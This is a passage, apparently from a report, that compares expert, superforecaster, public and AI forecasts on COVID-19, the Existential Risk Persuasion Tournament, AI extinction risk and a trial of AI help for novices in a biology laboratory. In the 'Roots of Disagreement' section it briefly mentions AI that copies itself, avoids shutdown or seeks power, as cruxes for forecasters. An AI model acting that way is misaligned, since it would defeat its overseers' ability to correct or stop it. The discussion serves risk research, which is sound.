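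In their 2022 review, Leech and Yagudin tentatively put a 33% probability on experts matching the best forecasters if they have basic training and are willing to forecast regularly, and a 40% probability on expertise helping more in complex fields such as machine learning. By 2023, they suspected that the best forecasters had an advantage of 10% or more over experts without forecasting training. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters, and argued for using superforecasters together with experts.

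Even a small average advantage could matter to an agency choosing a panel, because forecasters have public track records and most experts do not. Leech and Yagudin argue that an agency may therefore have to choose between one of the best forecasters and an average expert, even if the best expert would beat both. The agency could also find good forecasters among its experts by giving them scored practice questions.

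Specialists can also have information that generalists lack. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February 2022, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

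### COVID-19 forecasts by experts and the public

The pandemic let researchers score forecasts within weeks or months. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. For each of four questions about the end of the year, people gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The table gives each group's median estimate and the share of people whose range contained the outcome. The "numerate public" are the 524 members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

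| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

The experts were more accurate than the public on every question. Their median error on UK deaths was a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.3 for the numerate public and 3.8 for the whole public. For infections, the factors were 3.2, 8.0 and 25.5. But all three groups were overconfident. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, the numerate public's 0.7 and the whole public's 0.5.

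The median forecast of deaths was far too low in all three groups, so adding members of the public to a panel of these experts would not have corrected the error. The survey is limited, however, because its "experts" were volunteers recruited on social media, and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists. Three of the four outcomes are also estimates based on other research.

The public in this survey had no particular forecasting experience, so the result is weak evidence about skilled generalists. Recchia and colleagues also describe a more relevant comparison from early May 2020, when infectious disease modellers and Metaculus users both forecast American deaths by the end of the year. The modellers' median was 256,000 and the Metaculus users' was 197,000. The official count was 379,705, which was closer to the modellers' median. Both groups' 80% ranges contained the count, but the modellers'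 range was wide, from 118,000 to 1.2 million. According to Leech and Yagudin, Metaculus users beat a panel of experts on other questions about American cases and deaths.

### Pooling specialists and trained forecasters

The modellers' forecasts came from 13 surveys between February and May 2020, which McAndrew and Reich (2022) describe in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. Forty-one infectious disease modellers took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich combined their answers in a linear pool, which averages whole probability distributions instead of single estimates. If one expert is sure there will be 10,000 to 20,000 cases and another is sure there will be 30,000 to 40,000, the pool gives half its probability to each range. It therefore keeps some of the probability that a few dissenters place on extreme outcomes.

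This protected the group from its members' overconfidence. The pool's 90% ranges contained the number of cases in all thirteen surveys. Its median for cases by the end of the week was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys, but off by only 2.5% on average from the fifth onwards. Recchia and colleagues note that the count for 29 March, 139,061, was above the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 modellers who had answered. It was also outside the pool's 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500. The pool was more consistently accurate than any one expert, but it was rarely the most accurate forecast on a question.

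For *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing of a COVID-19 vaccine*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu surveyed trained forecasters and experts in vaccines and infectious disease each month from July to September 2020, and pooled their predictions. McAndrew (2020) reports that by September, before the final trial results, the pooled predictions of when a vaccine would arrive were reasonable. Pooled predictions can't show how well either group would have done alone.

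The questions about COVID-19 vaccines were close to technology risk because the vaccines were new. In Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19* (2020), the experts' median probability of at least ten serious adverse events was 98%, with an 80% range from 20% to 100%. Even a correct forecast would be a poor guide to how dangerous a vaccine was, since ten cases would be alarming among a few thousand people but not among hundreds of millions.

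*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 comparison between computer models and a crowd of 404 people from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. The crowd's median forecasts of weekly American deaths from COVID-19 were wrong by 7% on average, compared with 10% for a combination of up to 48 models. For cases, the errors were almost equal, at 33.5% for the crowd and 32.8% for the models.

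Studies in Germany, Poland and the UK found a different pattern, with people better than the combined models at forecasting cases and worse at forecasting deaths. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that the pattern held among self-described experts alone. Each study had only a few questions, so the differences between the crowds and the models could easily be due to chance.

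### What carries over to new technologies

Neither geopolitics nor a pandemic is a new technology. Both gave forecasters help that a panel on a new gene-editing technique might not have.

Elections, wars and epidemics have happened many times, so forecasters can start from a base rate. Some questions about new technologies also have base rates, such as how long a regulator takes to approve a product or how often laboratories report accidents. Generalists should be good at these. Where no past case is a close match, the choice of comparison matters more. A writer in UnHerd suspects that many forecasts of vaccine timing were too pessimistic because forecasters relied on how long vaccines had taken in normal times and on cautious statements by experts. If generalists start from what the experts say, both groups will make the same error.

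Feedback was also unusually quick. Codi and colleagues emailed participants about their accuracy after each round. Between the first and last surveys, the crowd's error fell from 58% to 15% for cases and from 60% to 15% for hospital admissions. A panel that meets once to estimate the chance of an accident in the next ten years can't learn this way. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters estimated the risk of global catastrophes, but most such forecasts will take decades to check.

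Finally, anyone could look up case numbers or read election polls. The crowd in Codi and colleagues' study did much worse at forecasting the spread of new variants, with an average error of 57%, and the researchers suggest that participants had fewer signals to go on. Recchia and colleagues suggest that their experts did well on death rates because they had seen early estimates. With a new technology, important evidence may be in unpublished laboratory results, which would give specialists a larger advantage.

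The methods for training forecasters and combining their forecasts are easier to apply to emerging technology risks than the results are. An agency can train its specialists to use base rates, score them on practice questions and average their probability distributions. It will probably also want some people who can explain how an accident would happen, because an adviser deciding which safeguard to add needs more than a probability. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts, and 56% of them cited a lack of interest in probability estimates.

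### AI forecasters

AI systems can now do much of what human generalists do. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting, uses questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and questions from public forecasting sites. Harford explains that a perfect forecaster would score 100 on its index and someone who always said 50% would score 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

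The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the difference between old and new questions. A test comparing the top system, made by Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which does not show a difference but doesn't prove that the two are equally good. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. It also points out that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had almost copied the market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it.

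Metaculus compares AI systems with people on current forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. As with select crowds of people, choosing the members well mattered more than having many of them. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

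The bots are good at the research that human generalists do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour what would take a skilled human forecaster a week. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but also describes their flaws, including overconfidence and a tendency to miss connections.

Less is known about the questions that matter most for technology policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a new rule would change the chance of an accident. Researchers Alexander interviewed thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would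 solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November.

Good AI forecasters give the agency with ten seats less reason to hire human generalists just to look up base rates and estimate probabilities from public information. The agency could get those estimates from a few well-tested systems and give the freed seats to specialists with unpublished knowledge of the technique or its possible harms. Ten similar systems would not be as useful as ten independent panellists, however, because they would share many of their errors. A human generalist might still be worth a seat for writing good questions or challenging the specialists' assumptions, but a record of accurate forecasts doesn't show that someone can do either.

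## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 to 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and specialists directly about the harms that a technology panel worries about, including human extinction. Wars, elections and epidemics are poor substitutes for those harms. The tournament also asked about dozens of nearer events, so the organisers could later check who had been right about them.

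The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 to 90 in each group. The experts came mostly from university departments, research laboratories and think tanks. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

For its analysis, the institute split the experts further into three groups: domain experts, experts from other fields, and people who study threats to human survival in general. An AI researcher counted as a domain expert on questions about AI but as an expert from another field on questions about nuclear war. The superforecasters were a fourth group. This design separates deep knowledge of the subject from general professional expertise, much as Tetlock had done with his "dilettantes".

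After forecasting alone, participants debated in teams. Superforecasters and experts were in separate teams at first and mixed teams later, and each team summarised its arguments for higher and lower forecasts in writing. For questions about 2024 and 2030, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the organisers promised prizes for accuracy after those dates. For questions about 2050 and 2100, they used the reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues had proposed, in which participants predicted the answers of other superforecasters and experts. The organisers also offered bonuses to people who predicted others' answers accurately and wrote persuasive explanations.

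### A large gap over the century

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The institute published the main results in 2023, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The table gives median probabilities for events by 2100. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

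| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The institute found that experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war. For extinction, however, the ratio of expert to superforecaster estimates was about the same for nuclear war as for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so some of the gap probably comes from a general view of how fragile the world is rather than from AI researchers' knowledge of AI.

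Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the wording to affect tournament participants less, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this. Its background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and participants may have stayed close to them.

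Reciprocal scoring seemed to support the lower estimates, because in both groups the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of disaster. Superforecasters also outscored experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so a good score may reflect familiarity with colleagues' views rather than insight into risks up to 2100.

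### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds on the long-range questions, even among the most active and even though persuading others could earn them money. On these questions, the tournament did not show the benefit an agency might expect from a mixed panel beyond averaging its members' opinions. The agency might expect specialists to explain the technology and generalists to question their assumptions, so that both reach better estimates.

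Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they run little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. The researchers note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

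The overestimate is good evidence of a bias in the worried group. The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because it would also appear if the two groups expected the next few years to go the same way but disagreed about what very advanced AI would do afterwards. Neither observation shows that the less worried group was right.

Some participants offered more practical explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said they had never known written comment threads to change anybody's mind on a subject this complicated, and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came, and found it hard to connect with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Time was also limited. The second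 participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and with 59 questions to debate, even a diligent team could give each one little time.

These complaints suggest that the tournament was a poor test of what ten people could achieve around a table, but they don't show that better discussion would have closed the gap. The institute's later experiment with 22 people, described below, removed several of the obstacles.

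### The first accuracy scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. (The 172 seems to count each deadline within the 59 questions separately.) Those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute published the scores in September 2025 and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

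The four groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between participants at the 50th and 57th percentiles if scores follow a bell curve. The difference was not statistically significant. Neither the domain experts' subject knowledge nor the superforecasters' forecasting skill gave them a clear advantage over the other group.

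As in the British COVID-19 survey, members of the public with neither specialist knowledge nor forecasting experience were much less accurate. The institute's sample of educated people scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the result doesn't suggest that anyone could fill the agency's ten seats.

Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Neither specialist nor general knowledge can add much on such questions. The specialists and generalists may therefore have done equally well mainly because of the 38 questions they were asked, and they could still differ on questions where the current trend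 doesn't continue.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a difference more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

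A panel of ten could expect most of that gain. Under the error formula for a panel's mean, ten people achieve 90% of the reduction in squared error that an unlimited number would, whatever the correlation between their errors. (The formula applies to means and not medians, so the figure is only a guide.)

The institute's summary does not compare the median of both groups combined with the median of superforecasters alone or experts alone. The gain of one standard deviation is therefore evidence for pooling many people, but not specifically for pooling people of different backgrounds. The published details on AI and climate technology give some idea of how a mixed panel would have done.

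### Faster AI, slower green technology

Both groups expected too little from AI and too much from green technology. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome for the AI questions, and each group's median forecast for the climate questions.

| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | Much higher AI score than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
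| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | Much higher AI score than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | Much higher AI score than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

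On average, domain experts gave the four AI outcomes a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The forecasts closed at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the experts anticipated more of the progress that followed. The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, where their forecast of the amount of CO₂ captured was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

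A panel with equal numbers from each group would probably have given forecasts between the two groups' on all six questions. Its average probability for the AI outcomes would have been about 17%, better than the superforecasters' and worse than the experts'. On hydrogen, the midpoint of the two medians is $4.00, which is $3.50 too low, compared with $4.00 too low for the experts and $3.00 for the superforecasters. Mixing the groups would have kept the agency from relying entirely on the less accurate one, which it couldn't have identified beforehand, but it would not have removed the error both groups shared.

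Judging by the same numbers, domain experts expect faster change in their own field than generalists do. They forecast faster progress in all six comparisons. This made them more accurate than the generalists on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. If the experts had simply known more, they should have been more accurate in both fields.

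Differences in confidence might also explain the AI results. Forecasters who are less sure of themselves spread their probabilities more widely, and so give more probability to surprisingly high scores, even if their central forecast is the same as everyone else's. But this would not explain the climate figures, which are medians, because spreading probabilities evenly around a forecast does not move its median. Other forecasts also point to a real difference in expectations about AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, AI experts generally predicted somewhat earlier dates for AI capabilities than other participants did, and gave higher probabilities to very large effects such as extreme economic growth. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the experts' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $65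 million, against $35 million for the superforecasters.

The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from two fields and the institute singled out these questions partly for their surprising outcomes. The gap between the two groups may also arise because superforecasters start from past rates of change and so lean towards expecting slow progress. That approach works in most years but fails when a technology starts to advance quickly. People may also enter a field because they already expect it to change the world, in which case their training has not made them optimistic about its speed.

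Expecting fast progress can raise or lower a specialist's estimate of risk. A specialist who expects a gene-editing technique to spread quickly may foresee more accidents, but one who expects rapid progress in safeguards may foresee fewer. The agency would therefore need to know whether its specialists were likely to overestimate the spread of the technique or the progress in safeguards.

### What short-run accuracy says about extinction

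The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk by 2100. The tournament's designers had hoped to use near-term scores to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. Governments would have had some reason to side with the most accurate participants if nearly all of them had given low estimates of extinction, or nearly all had given high ones.

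This result doesn't show whether the superforecasters' 1% or the experts' 6% is more accurate, and it doesn't prove that accuracy and long-run judgment are unrelated. With 169 people, the analysis could miss a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction by chance. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If only half the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.21.

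The more serious difficulty is that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. Scoring any number of outcomes that both groups considered equally likely would not show which group to believe.

The AI benchmarks are a partial exception, because the groups' forecasts differed. Domain experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Based on that result alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally on the speed of AI progress should now favor the experts by odds of 3.7 to 1. All four AI outcomes followed from the same general advance in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, greatly overstates the case for the experts.

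Establishing that the experts better understood the speed of AI progress would settle only part of the dispute. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 then rose to 1%, from the 0.225% they had given for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, though the follow-up question defined extinction a little differently and only 21 to 23 of these experts answered. The experts had been about nine times as worried as the superforecasters, and they were still six times as worried when both groups assumed the same date. Most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do or how people would respond.

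More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after it began instead of two or three. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and domain experts 9%. The outcome will therefore distinguish the two groups' accuracy more clearly than most of the other questions will, but it won't show how likely such a system is to kill anyone.

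### Who volunteered as an expert

The tournament's experts were volunteers, and about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard preventing human extinction, particularly extinction caused by AI, as one of the most important things anyone can do. A specialist who considers the risk negligible has less reason to spend months debating it. The experts' median risk estimate may therefore be higher than the median in their professions.

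The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement give another reason for doubt. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader argued that joining a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an academic, so the experts who took part and stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If those dropout rates apply to the whole tournament, superforecasters outnumbered experts by roughly three to two or more at the end, and the mixed teams were less balanced than intended.

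Membership of the effective altruism movement doesn't fully explain the experts' estimates, however. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is influential among effective altruists, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The tournament's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction alone, a narrower event, at 0.55%. If they had merely repeated the movement's opinions, their estimate should have been lower.

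The selection also affects the comparison of long-term estimates more than the accuracy scores. These particular experts were about as accurate as these superforecasters on 38 questions, but a typical virologist or AI researcher might not have done as well, or might not think extinction as likely. People with deep knowledge of AI disagree widely. In the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a later panel of experts puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The estimate an agency gets from a panel of "AI experts" therefore depends heavily on whom it invites.

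The superforecasters were not a random sample of good forecasters either. Another reader noticed that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record, estimated a higher risk of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster in the tournament. The reader admitted that these were a handful of cases from overlapping communities, but they show that a forecaster with a good record does not necessarily give a low estimate.

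### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

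The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts, and talking online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This addresses most of the complaints about the tournament, because participants had fewer questions, more conversation and enough time to understand the opposing case.

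The two sides still barely moved. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Some of the change had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

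The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. The institute gives an example of how this works for one person. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it does, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The current estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

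0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

A question is useful to a participant if their estimate of the risk would change substantially depending on the answer. It reduces disagreement if the answer would also bring the two sides' estimates closer together. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, while years without one would make the concerned participants worry less. But for the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

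Part of the reason is that the two sides wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in arguments about AI, would have changed few minds on either side.

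They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned participants put it at 88%. They differed on how long it would take AI to go far beyond that level, how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

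The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The sceptics spread their probability over the whole period, while the concerned participants put most of theirs before 2100.

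The institute traces part of the dispute to broader habits of thought. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Because the institute chose the participants for their disagreement, the project can't show how common either habit is among generalists or specialists. It suggests, though, that bringing both kinds of people together for eight weeks won't necessarily produce a joint estimate.

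If the agency filled five seats with sceptics who put the risk at 0.12% and five with concerned experts who put it at 20%, the mean would be about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 1.7%. The median would be 0.12% if six of the ten members were sceptics and 20% if six were concerned experts. When two groups are this far apart, the result depends almost entirely on who is chosen and how their estimates are combined. A government would learn more from the published estimates of both groups than from any single number.

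The gap may matter less for some decisions than for others. Several sceptics said they considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. In the original tournament, both groups also gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Either group would have given the same answer to a funder choosing which risk to study next, but not to a regulator deciding whether the yearly risk exceeded a fixed limit.

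## Forecasting how far AI helps novices in the biology laboratory

Nobody can score the tournament's extinction estimates before 2100. In 2025 the institute that ran the tournament found a smaller question about AI and harm that would have an answer within months. It asked virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters how much chatbots help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus, while a trial was under way to test this.

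The trial grew out of concern that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, had started to outscore biologists on written tests. METR (2026), written by one of the trial's authors, reports that OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If a model like that could coach a beginner through the practical work, many more people might be able to produce a dangerous virus, but a high score on a written test doesn't show that it could.

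### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. A randomly chosen 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All participants worked alone for eight weeks on a series of tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

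The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). With so few successes, the trial gave only an imprecise estimate of AI's effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success much rarer or more than doubled the rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at such low success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

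Other measures were more favorable to the models. In one core task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated the benefit at a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose this method after seeing how few people had finished. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave a modest benefit.

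### What the three groups expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report the forecasts that 77 people made before they knew the results. The table gives the median forecast for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

| Group | Forecasters | Internet alone | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|---|
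| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work with viruses, made the worst forecasts. For novices with language models, the superforecasters' median forecast was three times the observed success rate, and the virologists' was nearly eight times the observed rate. Chance can't account for the virologists' error. The numbers of novices who finished are compatible with true success rates of roughly 3% to 15% for the internet group and 2% to 13% for the group with models. The superforecasters' 8% for the internet group was within that group's range, and their 16% for the group with models was a little above its range, but the virologists' forecasts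 were far outside both ranges.

The virologists' main mistake, however, was to overestimate what an unsupervised novice can do in eight weeks, which the superforecasters judged better. The two groups expected similar gains from AI in percentage points, ten for the virologists and eight for the superforecasters. The virologists' median forecast with models was 1.3 times their median without, while the superforecasters' median doubled, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters thought. The trial's interval for the true ratio includes both 1.3 and 2, so the trial can't show which group better judged how much AI helps.

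If the agency had filled its panel with five typical superforecasters and five typical virologists, the mean forecasts would have been 19% and 28%. These are more accurate than the virologists' forecasts but much less accurate than the superforecasters'. Averaging could not cancel the errors because the typical member of every group guessed too high.

### How much weight the ranking can carry

Parry and colleagues used t-tests to compare the groups. A t-test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference in averages at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

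| Comparison | Internet alone | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | p = 0.179 | p = 0.065 |
| Superforecasters against all experts | p = 0.727 | p = 0.239 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. The lowest p-value was 0.065, and four independent tests would produce at least one value that low about 24% of the time if the groups were all alike. But a high p-value here is poor evidence that the groups agreed, because the test compares means, and a few extreme forecasts can hide a clear difference between typical members. For the internet group, the superforecasters' median was 8.2% and the experts' was 20%, yet the p-value was 0.727.

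The researchers also used a bootstrap to compare the medians directly. They repeatedly drew a new set of forecasters at random from the real ones, allowing the same person to be picked more than once, and recalculated each group's median to see how much the result depended on who happened to be in the sample. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, biosecurity experts came next and virologists gave the highest. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems a little strong when up to a quarter of the draws gave a different one.

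Their ranking of individual forecasters supports the same conclusion. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologist in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions were about one experiment in which novices did badly.

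This last problem is more serious than the small samples. A group that tends to give low numbers will look skilful whenever the answer is low. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If they had been right, the virologists' 40% would have been almost perfect and the superforecasters' 16% far too low. The superforecasters' caution about change had already made them less accurate on AI benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It helped them here, but one trial isn't enough to distinguish caution from insight, however many people forecast it.

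A much larger collection of forecasts suggests that the virologists' poor result was not a fluke. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects. Expertise in the field did not make them more accurate, though academics did slightly better than non-academics. Some people forecast well across several studies, which supports choosing panellists by their record. These were social science projects, so they are weaker evidence about biologists, whose specialist knowledge may be more useful for predicting experiments. More direct evidence should come from a large ongoing randomised trial, described on the Social Science Prediction Platform, of whether expertise close to a project's topic helps people forecast the results of biomedical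 research.

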